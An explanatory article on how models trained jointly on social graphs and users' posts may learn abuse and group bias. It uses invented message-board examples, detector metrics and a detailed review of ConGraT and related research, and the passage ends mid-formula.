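# How models trained on social graphs and users' posts learn bias and abuse

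## Social graphs, posts and embeddings, and the risk in outline

A social media platform records whom each user follows, whose posts they answer or share, and what they write. A joint graph-text model is a machine-learning model trained on both the connections and the text. Researchers build such models to sort users into groups, predict which users will connect, and find abusive posts. The training data contains users' prejudices and quarrels, so a model that learns the data well may learn those too.

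### A network of five users

Take five invented users of a town's message board. All ties between them are mutual.

| User | Ties | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Chloe | "Thirty people came to clean the river today." |
| Ben | Ana, Chloe | "Bring gloves on Saturday, the nettles are back." |
| Chloe | Ana, Ben, Dev | "No bus to the river again this weekend." |
| Dev | Chloe, Eli | "Nobody cares about your damn river." |
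| Eli | Dev | "With respect, people of that religion should not teach children." |

Each user is a node and each tie is an edge. The five nodes and five edges make up a social graph, and adding the posts makes it a text-attributed graph. *TaLK* (2026), a paper on shrinking datasets of this kind, writes such a graph as a pair (X, A). X is the collection of texts. A is the adjacency matrix, a square grid with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 everywhere else. With the users in the order above, Chloe's row is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Scientific papers joined by citations, with their abstracts as the texts, also form a text-attributed graph.

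To compare users or posts, a model first turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds, chosen so that similar items lie close together. Ana and Ben both write about volunteering at the river, so their posts should be close to each other and farther from Eli's.

A language model produces the posts' embeddings. It learns to estimate how likely a sequence of words is, and in doing so learns which words and phrases appear in similar contexts. Some language models also write text.

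A graph neural network computes the users' embeddings by message passing, a step in which each node combines its neighbours' embeddings with its own. In a simplified example, each embedding is a single number for the hostility of the user's post: 0 for Ana, Ben and Chloe, 0.6 for Dev and 0.9 for Eli. Each round of message passing replaces a user's number with the average of that number and all the neighbours' numbers. After one round, Chloe's number is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.15, though she only complained about a bus. Dev's falls to 0.5 and Eli's to 0.75. After a second round, Ana's rises to 0.05, even though she has no tie to Dev or Eli.

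A real network has no number labelled "hostility", and it learns how to combine information from neighbours instead of taking a plain average. One common type, the graph attention network, gives each neighbour its own weight, as the survey *Large Language Models Meet Text-Attributed Graphs* (2025) explains. Training could lead such a network to reduce Dev's effect on Chloe or increase it.

Borrowing from neighbours makes sense only if neighbours resemble one another, as they often do. Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others who are like them. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) connects it with shared beliefs, stereotypes, demographic traits and habits of speech. In the invented network, the three people who write about getting to the river or cleaning it all know each other, and the two hostile posts come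 from neighbours. But Chloe and Dev are connected even though they are unalike, and averaging misleads most at ties like theirs.

### Toxicity, abuse, hate speech and group bias

Researchers who use software to measure hostile language usually measure toxicity. For most of the past decade, their standard tool has been Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". Dev's post fits this definition because it is rude and may well make Ana stop posting, though it targets no social group.

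Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but many research papers use the tool's scores. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it, and the findings are a reason to read any toxicity figure with some care. The tool's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to the human raters accepted either. The link between toxicity and people leaving is also doubtful, because in one experiment the paper cites, removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there. The tool also scores each short text without information about its author, its target or the conversation around it.

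Mishra and colleagues define abuse by its purpose, as any expression "meant to denigrate or offend a particular person or group". Under this definition, Dev's post is abuse if he wants to belittle Ana, but not if the two are old friends and he is teasing her in the same words. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, criticise the practice of scoring text in isolation, since the same words can serve as an attack, a sign of affection or a quotation. They would define toxicity by reception. An audience must perceive a breach of its norms and suffer stress as a result, and toxicity is zero if either part is zero. A profane insult in Chinese to someone who reads no Chinese would score low. Their framework is not a finished tool, and stress is hard to observe at scale, but their criticism helps explain the appeal of social graphs, because ties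 between users supply some of the missing context.

Abuse can be explicit, with slurs or threats, or implicit, and it can target one person or a whole group. Eli's post is implicit and targets a group. Mishra and colleagues consider both implicit abuse and abuse aimed at groups harder for people and machines to interpret than open abuse.

Harassment is abuse directed at a specific person, and it often involves a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. *The State of Online Harassment* (Vogels, 2021), a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, covers six behaviours. Vogels classed offensive name-calling and purposeful embarrassment as less severe, and physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment and sustained harassment as more severe. A model that processes one post at a time is poorly suited to detecting stalking or a sustained campaign, because each message may look harmless on its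 own.

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of hate speech as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are, for instance their religion, ethnicity or gender. Eli's sentence is courteous, but tone does not matter under this definition. The sentence qualifies because it would bar people from a profession for their faith. Criticism of a doctrine of that religion would not qualify, because the definition covers people and excludes tenets of faith, states and public offices. It is not a legal definition, and international human rights law has no universal one.

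Researchers define abuse and related terms differently. Mishra and colleagues count both harassment and hate speech as forms of abuse. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which introduces a dataset of toxic language, instead treats abusive language as one category of toxicity, alongside hate speech and sexual harassment, and notes that other researchers use the terms interchangeably. Two studies of "hate speech" may therefore have trained their models on quite different kinds of content.

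Group bias is a pattern in how a system treats people across many cases, whereas a single post can be toxic, abusive or hateful. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups, arising from historical and structural differences in power. This includes stereotypes, unequal access to opportunities, and systems that work less well on one group's variety of a language.

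A model can show this last kind of bias without producing a hostile word. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a widely used toxicity classifier on texts in African-American English and Standard American English, and it scored the African-American English texts 1.8 times as toxic on average. Ghimire stresses that such scores lead to posts being removed only once someone picks a threshold and a platform acts on every score above it.

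### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold has read 1,000 posts, 100 of them abusive. The harmless posts come in two dialects.

| Posts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless, majority dialect | 24 | 776 | 800 |
| Harmless, minority dialect | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| All | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags. Here it is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. The rate is 3% for the majority dialect and 16% for the minority dialect, so a harmless post in the minority dialect is more than five times as likely to be flagged.

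F1 balances false alarms against missed cases. Of the 120 flagged posts, 80 were abusive, which gives a precision of 0.67. Of the 100 abusive posts, the detector caught 80, a recall of 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. F1 doesn't depend on whose harmless posts the detector flagged. It would still be 0.73 if all 40 false alarms were posts in the minority dialect, so a good F1 is not evidence that the detector treats speakers of different dialects equally.

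F1 also depends on how common abuse is. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were abusive, the same detector with the same error rates would raise about 44 false alarms and make 8 correct flags, and its F1 would drop to roughly 0.26. Abuse is fairly rare in ordinary use, as Mishra and colleagues point out, so F1 measured on a dataset rich in abuse will overstate how well a detector would perform there.

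AUC, short for area under the curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose a hate speech detector gives Eli's post 0.7, Dev's 0.8, Chloe's 0.3, Ana's 0.2 and Ben's 0.1, and only Eli's is hate speech. Dev's post scores higher than Eli's because it is rude, but Eli's scores higher than the other three, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

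Such confusion can make a measurement unreliable. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in congressional tweets. The highest F1 score at any threshold was 0.33.

### The ConGraT warning and its four premises

In *ConGraT*, Brannon, Kang and colleagues (2023) presented a joint model that places users and their posts in one shared embedding space. They warned that applying the method to existing networks carries a risk of "learning and reproducing biases or toxic behavior exhibited in those datasets". They judged the risk "likely to be greatest on social media datasets", given how much harassment and toxic behaviour occurs there, but noted that for applications such as detecting hate speech and toxicity, "this may be the intended behavior".

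Brannon and colleagues offered this as an ethical consideration and not as a finding. They evaluated the model on classifying nodes, predicting links and modelling language, and none of those tasks measures bias or toxicity. The warning also leaves the mechanism unstated. Spelled out, it rests on four premises:

1. The training data contains abuse, and patterns that differ between social groups.
2. The abuse and the group patterns go with who has ties to whom.
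3. Joint training stores that connection in the embeddings.
4. Later uses of the embeddings, such as scoring users, recommending connections or generating text, act on it.

The full warning, that harm can come from users' social ties as well as their text, depends on all four claims. Any of them could be false for a given platform or model, and the sections below test each one against the evidence.

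Social media data almost certainly contains abuse, though a network of medical abstracts might not. It is less obvious that abuse is linked to social ties. Brannon and colleagues assume that ties and texts are related, and concede that joint training should bring no benefit where they are not. But a model can benefit from that relation without learning anything about abuse. If friends shared topics and home towns while abusive users were scattered at random, the ties would improve the model but would not help identify abusive users. Mishra and colleagues also caution that a dataset which keeps only a user's abusive comments makes homophily look more useful for detection than it is.

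On storage, *FairProp* (2026), a paper on fairer graph neural networks, supports the concern that passing information along edges can perpetuate or amplify structural biases between groups. The toy calculation above shows how this could happen, although averaging moved the numbers in both directions, raising Chloe's and lowering Eli's. There is little research on the combined case. The survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) describes fairness methods that account for both graph structure and language-model bias as largely underexplored.

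A biased embedding does not guarantee a biased decision either. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which bias measured inside a language model correlated poorly with bias in the tasks people then used it for. The last premise therefore needs evidence from actual uses rather than from measurements of the embeddings.

The same four premises give reason to hope that social graphs could improve hate speech detection. A text-only detector might pass Eli's courteous sentence, while one that also used data on Eli's circle of hostile acquaintances might catch it. The second detector would also have data on Chloe's tie to Dev.

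## How a model learns from ties and text together

Researchers who build a joint model must choose where to combine the ties and the text. Some combine them only in a final classifier. Others feed information about the network into a language model, or train a graph network and a language model together until their outputs match. This choice bears on the warning from Brannon and colleagues because it determines whether a link between ties and abuse ends up in the embeddings, where it would carry over to every later use, or only in one classifier that its owner can replace.

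### A user embedding attached to a text embedding

The simplest design computes two separate embeddings, one for the author's position in the graph and one for the wording of the post, and joins them end to end. A classifier then learns from labelled posts which combinations of values in the joined embedding are associated with abuse.

Many researchers represent a post's author using node2vec (Grover and Leskovec, 2016), which adapts a method from language processing. The earlier method gives each word an embedding that helps predict the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Node2vec takes random walks from user to user along their ties and treats each walk like a sentence.

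On the five-user message board, a walk that starts at Ana goes first to Ben or Chloe, with equal chance. Within three steps it visits Ben three times out of four, but Eli only one time in twelve, because the only route runs through Chloe and Dev. Node2vec looks for the embeddings that make the observed visits most probable:

maximise Σᵤ log Pr(N(u) | f(u))

Here f(u) is the embedding of user u, and N(u) is the set of users that walks from u reached. The method treats the visits as independent, so the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of its members. For one member n, the probability is

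Pr(n | f(u)) = exp(f(n) · f(u)) / Σᵥ exp(f(v) · f(u))

The raised dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. It is large when the embeddings point the same way. The sum runs over every user v in the network, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Walks from Ana and from Ben reach mostly the same people, so both their embeddings need large dot products with those people's embeddings and end up close together.

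Two settings control how readily a walk turns back and how far it goes from its start. According to Grover and Leskovec, walks that stay near the start reveal users' roles, such as being the hub of a circle, while walks that go further reveal communities.

Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, describe these effects the other way round, but they kept both settings at their defaults, which favour neither. They worked with 16,202 tweets that earlier researchers had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Their graph held 1,836 of the tweets' authors and 7,561 ties, with a tie wherever one author followed another. Node2vec gave each author 200 numbers. Mishra and colleagues appended these to features of the tweet's text, which in one version were counts of short strings of letters.

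Two details of the data limit what such a classifier can learn from the ties. Around 400 authors had no ties to anyone else in the graph and all received the same embedding, a list of zeros. The racist tweets came from only five authors, so for that class an author's embedding could do little more than identify the author.

A node2vec embedding contains no information about what anyone wrote. Dev's and Eli's embeddings would not change if they posted only recipes. *Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) contrasts this with a graph neural network, whose author embeddings also reflect whether the authors' tweets were abusive. With node2vec, the link between a part of the network and abuse exists only in the classifier. A new classifier trained on the same embeddings to predict, say, favourite sports would not contain that link.

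The attached design improves abuse detection when the graph describes a conversation. Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour (2025), in *Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings*, used 2,545 chat messages from a French online game, 655 of them abusive. For each message, they built a graph of who was talking to whom just before and after it. They measured F1 from 0 to 100, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes.

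| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best text embedding | 81.02 |
| Best graph embedding | 80.61 |
| Both embeddings | 86.27 |
| Text embedding with hand-made graph measures | 87.06 |

The best graph embedding relied partly on text, because it used software that classified each exchange as friendly or hostile based on the messages. But another graph embedding that used no text scored 80.34, so the structure of a conversation alone contains a good deal of information about abuse.

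The graph and text methods also catch different abusive messages. Only the graph method caught "shoutout to Yuuki!", which was abusive because its author kept repeating it. It missed a rude order to leave the chat, which the text method caught, because nobody reacted and the conversation went on. These results come from one small dataset, and the graphs include what people did after the message, so a platform could not use such graphs to check a post before anyone saw it.

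### A language model given a fixed embedding

A second design lets the social graph influence how a model processes words. It usually starts from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is trained to predict hidden words in a text from the remaining words. It turns each word or piece of a word into an embedding, and later layers combine these embeddings.

In *LMSOC*, Kulkarni, Mishra and Haghighi (2021) appended one more embedding to that sequence to represent the text's social context. BERT's later layers could then use it like any word's embedding. The researchers froze this embedding, so training changed how BERT used it but not its values.

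The researchers tested years and cities as contexts, not users. They connected each city to its five nearest neighbours, ran node2vec on the graph, and trained the model on 10 million tweets from ten large US cities. They then had it complete sentences such as "I reside in the state of ..." for 50 cities, 40 of which were missing from the training tweets. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. LMSOC scored 0.78 and plain BERT 0.28. When given the embedding for Dallas, one of the missing cities, LMSOC ranked Texas first.

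The Dallas result is the most relevant to social networks. The model was trained on no tweets from Dallas, but the graph placed the city near others covered by its training text. If the nodes were people, the model could likewise base its expectations of a newcomer on their neighbours before the newcomer had posted anything. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the method as suitable for other social contexts, but their experiments do not show how well it would work for a network of users.

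Karpov and Kartashev (2021), in *SocialBERT*, came closer to that case. They computed embeddings for about 310,000 groups on VKontakte, a social network whose users mostly speak Russian. Each group had at least 5,000 members, and groups with many members in common received similar embeddings. The researchers left out individual users, partly because many never write anything.

Karpov and Kartashev tried two ways of giving BERT a group's embedding. Adding it to the marker at the start of each text barely helped. Replacing one of BERT's layers with 32 parallel copies, and using the group's embedding to weight the copies, worked better. They measured the effect by perplexity, a measure of a language model's uncertainty about a word. A perplexity of 3 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among three equally likely options. For new posts from groups in the training data, perplexity fell from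 2.83 to 2.62. The gain was almost as large for groups outside the training data. For them, the training loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.095, compared with 0.107 for the known groups.

The paper's examples are harmless. Plain BERT predicted "Autumn" as the word before "embankment". Given the embedding of groups from Saint Petersburg, the model predicted "Nevskaya", after the city's river. The embedding of a data science group changed its completion of "Big ..." from "bro" to "data".

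This mechanism is not limited to rivers and jargon. If members of a group habitually insult a minority, a model that predicts the group's posts well should predict the insults too. Karpov and Kartashev did not look for this effect, but they hoped their work would lead to models that take an author's network position into account when generating text, and the effect would matter most there.

In both of these models, the network affects how the model processes text, but the text never changes the frozen embeddings of cities or groups. An abusive group would have the same embedding as a polite one with the same members.

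### Two encoders trained to agree

ConGraT (contrastive graph-text pretraining) removes that restriction by training both halves together. Brannon and colleagues modelled it on CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match pictures with their captions. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. In ConGraT, a matching pair is a user and a post they wrote.

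The model trains on small batches of pairs, at most 36 in the experiments, and no user appears twice in a batch. The text encoder, a language model already trained on other text, reads each post and averages its word embeddings into one. The graph encoder, a graph attention network, produces an embedding for each user. A small network after each encoder maps its embeddings into a shared space, where each has 768 numbers, so that the model can compare a post directly with a user.

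It then compares every post in the batch with every user and enters the results in a square grid:

C(i, j) = e^τ × cos(T(tᵢ), G(vⱼ))

- tᵢ is the i-th post in the batch, and vⱼ is the j-th user.
- T is the text encoder, and G is the graph encoder.
- cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
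- e^τ is a scaling factor that the model adjusts during training. It started at about 33, since τ began at 3.5.

Each row of the grid holds one post's scores for all the users, and each column holds one user's scores for all the posts. The correct pairs lie on the diagonal.

The next step turns a row into probabilities. The probability that post i belongs to user j is exp(C(i, j)) divided by the sum of exp(C(i, k)) over all users k in the batch. Cross-entropy then measures how far these probabilities are from a target:

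H(rowᵢ, Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ Pᵢ(j) × log pᵢ(j)

Here pᵢ(j) is the model's probability for user j, and Pᵢ(j) is the target for the same user. The columns work the same way, except that the question becomes which post belongs to a given user. The full loss, the number that training tries to make small, averages the two:

L(B; α) = (1 / 2N) × Σᵢ [H(rowᵢ, Pᵢ) + H(columnᵢ, Qᵢ)]

B is the batch, N is the number of pairs in it, and Qᵢ is the target for the i-th column. The weight α, between 0 and 1, controls how the targets treat users who are similar in the graph:

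Pᵢ = (1 − α) × 1ᵢ + α × sᵢ

The term 1ᵢ puts all the weight on the true author. The term sᵢ spreads the weight over everyone in the batch in proportion to their graph similarity to the author, with the shares scaled to add up to 1. Qᵢ has the same form. Brannon and colleagues give two posts the same similarity as their authors, so the same numbers apply to rows and columns.

### A worked example

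Suppose a batch contains three users, A, B and C, and the model has to place a post by A. User A shares many neighbours with B and few with C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph similarity to A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of the total | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Target with α = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target with α = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The similarities add up to 2, and dividing each by 2 gives the shares in the second row. With α = 0.1, A's target is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, B's is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and C's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

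The cross-entropy for the row is lowest, at 0.22, when the model's probabilities match this target exactly. If the model swaps the probabilities for B and C, it rises to 0.27. With α = 0, the same swap would make no difference, because only the probability given to A would count. If the model were almost certain of A, giving it 0.998 and each of the others 0.001, the cross-entropy under α = 0.1 would be higher still, at 0.35. Training therefore favours placing A's post slightly towards B. With a scaling factor of 33, the loss is lowest when the post's cosine similarity with A is about 0.10 higher than with B and 0.14 higher than with C.

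Brannon and colleagues calculate the similarity of two users from the number of neighbours they share, whether or not they have a tie to each other. On the message board, Ana and Dev have no tie, but both know Chloe. Training with α above 0 would therefore reward the model for placing Ana's post about the river clean-up a little closer to Dev, who swore at her. Dev even counts as more similar to Ana than Chloe does, because the calculation corrects for Chloe's larger number of ties.

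This spreading helps only in moderation. Brannon and colleagues tried four values of α on a network of medical papers. The AUC for predicting citations was 0.956 with α = 0, 0.979 with α = 0.1 and 0.977 with α = 0.5, but it fell to 0.897 with α = 1, where the loss gives the true author only a share of the weight based on similarity.

### How ties enter when α is 0

Setting α to 0 removes graph similarity from the targets, but the model still uses the graph, because the graph encoder computes each user's embedding by message passing. In the Twitter experiment, each user started with an embedding of their profile text, and the graph encoder had three layers, so information could travel across three ties. On the message board, Eli is three ties from Ana, so Eli's profile could affect Ana's embedding. The text encoder learns to map Ana's posts close to that embedding.

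Whenever the embeddings of a post and its author are too far apart, training changes both encoders, so the text encoder learns something about users' circles and the graph encoder learns something about their writing. Unlike in the designs with frozen embeddings, an abusive circle and a polite one could end up with different embeddings here because of what their members write.

The loss falls whenever the model finds a feature of the writing that helps tell one author from another, such as a topic, a dialect, a place name or a habit of insulting people. No part of the loss is specific to abuse. If Dev, Eli and their friends shared a hostile style, the model could efficiently match hostile posts to that part of the graph by giving the two similar embeddings. Hostility spread evenly over all users would not help with the matching, though the text encoder might still recognise it from its earlier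 training.

### What the Twitter experiment found

Brannon and colleagues trained ConGraT on three networks, one of which was social. The social network consisted of 8,721 public figures in politics, media and entertainment, 2,373,956 follow ties among them and 167,558 of their tweets, up to 20 per person, collected in May 2021. The text encoders were MPNet, with about 109 million parameters, and DistilGPT-2, with about 82 million. Both are very small compared with the language models of 2026.

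The researchers set aside a fifth of the users for testing, with all their tweets, and removed every tie between these users and the rest. They then trained simple classifiers to predict personal traits, using either a user's embedding from the graph encoder or only the embedding of a tweet. The table gives the AUC of the best ConGraT version and of the best competing model.

| Trait | Input | ConGraT | Best baseline |
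|---|---|---|---|
| Party | User embedding | 0.986 | 0.757 |
| Party | Tweet embedding | 0.796 | 0.769 |
| Region | User embedding | 0.780 | 0.678 |
| Region | Tweet embedding | 0.693 | 0.606 |

The baseline for users was a graph attention network with the same architecture, trained without the tweets. There were three baselines for tweets: a language model trained on the text alone, LinkBERT, which learned from pairs of linked texts, and the researchers' own adaptation of SocialBERT and LMSOC, which used a frozen network embedding. At predicting party, the adaptation's best AUC was 0.676, below the text-only model's 0.769, so adding such an embedding does not always help.

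The party result for users is striking, but it needs two qualifications. Only 434 people in the dataset had a party label, so the test used fewer than a hundred of them. Joint training also helped the encoder find a pattern that was already available from the follow ties alone. When Brannon and colleagues repeated the experiment with starting embeddings made from the ties instead of the profiles, every graph model, including the baseline, separated Democrats from Republicans perfectly.

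The text encoder predicted the region of a tweet's author better than models that had never trained together with a graph encoder, even though it received only the tweet at test time, with no list of followers and no user embedding. Many Twitter ties connect people who live near each other. During training, the encoder had to place tweets near users whose embeddings reflected those ties, and its weights apparently came to encode which ways of writing go with which part of the country.

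A company could therefore train a text encoder jointly on posts and a social graph, discard the graph, and accurately describe the result as a model that only reads text. The model would still apply associations it had learned from other people's ties, even to authors who had never joined the network. An AUC of 0.693 is modest, so the effect on any one tweet is weak, but it held up when the researchers changed the starting embeddings (0.692 against 0.606).

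ConGraT also predicted missing follow ties by taking the dot product of two users' embeddings. In the main result, its best AUC was 0.806, against 0.723 for the best baseline, even though the baseline had trained for this task and ConGraT had not. But when the starting embeddings came from the ties, the baseline did better, reaching 0.875 against 0.826 for the best ConGraT version. The claim that adding text improves link prediction on social networks is therefore weaker than it looks from the main result.

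Brannon and colleagues took the jointly trained text encoder, trained it further to predict the next word, and compared it with a model that had learned from the same tweets without the graph. The jointly trained model had a perplexity of 16.07, versus 16.44 for the other. This improvement of about 2% was statistically significant but small. Perplexity also weights all words equally, so it can't show whether a model got better at predicting insults or place names.

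The researchers also tested whether joint training stores the relation between ties and text by checking whether tweets with similar embeddings came from users with similar embeddings. For the DistilGPT-2 version, the correlation between the two sets of distances was about 0.04 with separate training and about 0.32 with joint training. For the network of medical papers, it rose to 0.67 or more. When the researchers compared the tweets' embeddings with a measure of closeness based only on the follow graph, the correlation stayed at or below about 0.05. Joint training on Twitter therefore made the two encoders' embeddings more consistent with each other, but the distances between tweets still poorly predicted how close their users were in the follow graph.

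### From traits to toxicity

The experiments support part of the third premise, that joint training stores connections between ties and text in the embeddings. They show this for region and, less clearly, for party. They do not show it for abuse, because the researchers did not measure abuse in the embeddings or the language model. Region may also be an unusually favourable case, because Twitter ties follow geography closely.

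The sample is poorly suited to studying abuse. It contains only posts by public figures, such as politicians and actors, who have reputations to protect. It excludes the strangers who insult them, along with those insults. A network of ordinary accounts might show a much stronger link between ties and abuse, or a weaker one if most abusive users act alone.

Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could have people rate the posts for abuse, then check whether the ratings are easier to predict from jointly trained embeddings than from text-only ones. Repeating the training with the ties shuffled at random would show whether any gain came from the graph. For generated text, they could give the jointly trained and text-only language models the same openings and compare how often the continuations are abusive.

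In *ValueGraph*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a later joint model on 461,198 Reddit and Twitter conversations, with replies as the ties. They object to the assumption that users who interact must be alike, since people often reply to the same post because they disagree about it. They instead estimate each user's moral outlook from the wording of their posts, using ten scores for themes such as care, fairness and loyalty, and move the embeddings of users with similar scores closer together. They evaluated the model on detecting bots and on working out whether a user supports or opposes a claim, so toxicity remains untested here too.

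In *GASTON*, Wloch, Hebert and colleagues (2026) tested a joint model on abusive language. It beat a text-only model at detecting hate speech but not at scoring toxicity. Both tasks measure how well a model recognises abuse in other people's posts, not whether it would reproduce that abuse.

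## Group bias in embeddings, and how ties can amplify it

Brannon and colleagues' joint training produced a text encoder that predicted an author's region from a single tweet. Whether that counts as bias depends on the definition. Researchers use the word when an embedding reveals which group a person belongs to, when a language model writes stereotypes about the group, and when a system in use makes more mistakes about the group's members or gives them worse outcomes. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

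### Three things called bias

A trait is readable from an embedding if a simple classifier can use the embedding to predict the trait better than by guessing. Readability may threaten privacy, but it does not by itself mean that anyone has been treated worse.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, studied stereotypes in generated text, which they divide into local and global bias. Local bias concerns the next word. A model has it if changing the group in the opening of a sentence, such as "he worked as a" to "she worked as a", changes the probabilities of the words that follow:

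p(w | c₁) ≠ p(w | c₂)

Here w is the next word, and c₁ and c₂ are the two openings. To measure global bias, which concerns whole sentences, the model completes both openings and a classifier scores how favourably each sentence portrays its subject. The bias is the difference between the scores. In one of the paper's examples, the man "was known for being strong and assertive" and the woman for "being quiet and shy". The pair repeats a stereotype, although neither sentence is abusive.

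A model should keep associations that the context justifies. After "The man performing surgery is a", it should favour "doctor" because of the surgery, and just as strongly if the sentence is about a woman. Liang and colleagues therefore tested models on 15,162 sentence openings about gender and 1,176 about religion, taken from real text such as Reddit posts and reviews, and checked that the models still predicted sensible words. They left the unfair allocation of jobs or credit for later work.

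Unequal treatment appears only when a system makes predictions about people. Researchers who study graph neural networks usually measure it by two gaps between groups. The statistical parity gap is the difference in how often the model gives each group a positive prediction:

|Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

Here ŷ is the prediction and s is the group. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, calculated only for people whose true label is positive.

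An embedding can reveal a user's group without causing unequal error rates. Suppose each user's embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for users in the north of a country and −1 for users in the south. The second measures how hostile the user's posts are, and harmless users have the same distribution of scores in both regions. A detector flags everyone whose second number is above 0.7. The first number reveals the user's region, but the detector doesn't use it, so the false positive rate is the same in the north and the south.

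Now suppose the people who labelled the training posts often mistook southern slang for hostility. A detector trained on their labels would match those labels better if it also used the first number. If it added 0.2 to every southerner's score, it would flag a harmless southerner who scored 0.55 before the addition and pass a northerner with the same original score. The embeddings are identical in both cases, so the labels caused the unequal errors, although the embeddings made them possible.

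Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word embeddings was linked to errors in hundreds of trained models that used them. They measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They then used the embeddings in two applications, hate speech detection and working out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured differences in precision and recall between groups. They made the associations weaker or stronger by altering the training text or moving the embeddings, and measured both kinds of bias again. The two rose and fell together in a handful of conditions, but in most there was no correlation or a negative one.

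*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) fairly objects that most of the paired measurements concerned different biases. For example, an association between women and family need not affect errors on tweets that insult women. The mismatch weakens the case that bias in embeddings is harmless, but it does not show that such bias predicts errors. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) also reports poor correlations across 19 language models and measures of toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes.

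### How averaging sharpens a group signal

Message passing can make a group readable even if no single user's data reveals much about it. A short calculation shows why.

Suppose northerners and southerners are two groups of equal size, and their posts differ in one feature, such as how often they use a certain phrase. Relative to the overall average, the feature has a mean of +μ for northerners and −μ for southerners. Individual values follow a bell curve around each group's mean, with standard deviation σ.

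The best guess from one user's feature is "north" if the feature is above zero and "south" if it is below. This guess is right with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. If μ/σ is 0.25, the guess is right about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

We now replace the user's feature with the average of d neighbours' features, whose individual variations are independent. A share h of these neighbours belongs to the user's own group.

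1. For a northerner, the expected average is hμ − (1 − h)μ = (2h − 1)μ. For a southerner, it is the same with a minus sign.
2. Averaging d independent values divides their standard deviation by √d, which leaves σ/√d.
3. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore (2h − 1)√d × μ/σ.

With h = 0.8 and d = 20, the ratio is 0.6 × 4.47 × 0.25 = 0.67. Φ(0.67) is 0.75, so the guess is now right 75% of the time. Averaging shrank the distance between the two groups' means to 60% of its original size, but it shrank the individual variation to 22%, so the groups overlap less than before.

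The result depends strongly on h. The table keeps d at 20 and μ/σ at 0.25.

| Share of neighbours from own group | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 59% |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 1.01 | 84% |

When h is one half, the two groups' contributions cancel and the average contains no information about the user's group. Averaging strengthens the signal only if (2h − 1)√d is greater than 1, so h must exceed about 0.61 with 20 neighbours and 0.75 with four. A network where most ties cross between groups can be just as revealing. At h = 0.2 the ratio is −0.67, and anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the guess and be right 75% of the time.

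These numbers are only an illustration. Real neighbours resemble each other in ways unrelated to region, so their variations are not independent and averaging removes less noise. A second round of message passing reuses many of the same people, so it adds less than the first. A trained network may also suppress a group signal that does not help its task.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, proved a more general version. They used random graphs with independently drawn ties, and features that follow bell curves with different means but the same spread in both groups. A standard round of message passing then increases the bias if

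(ν₁ − ν₂)² × min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1

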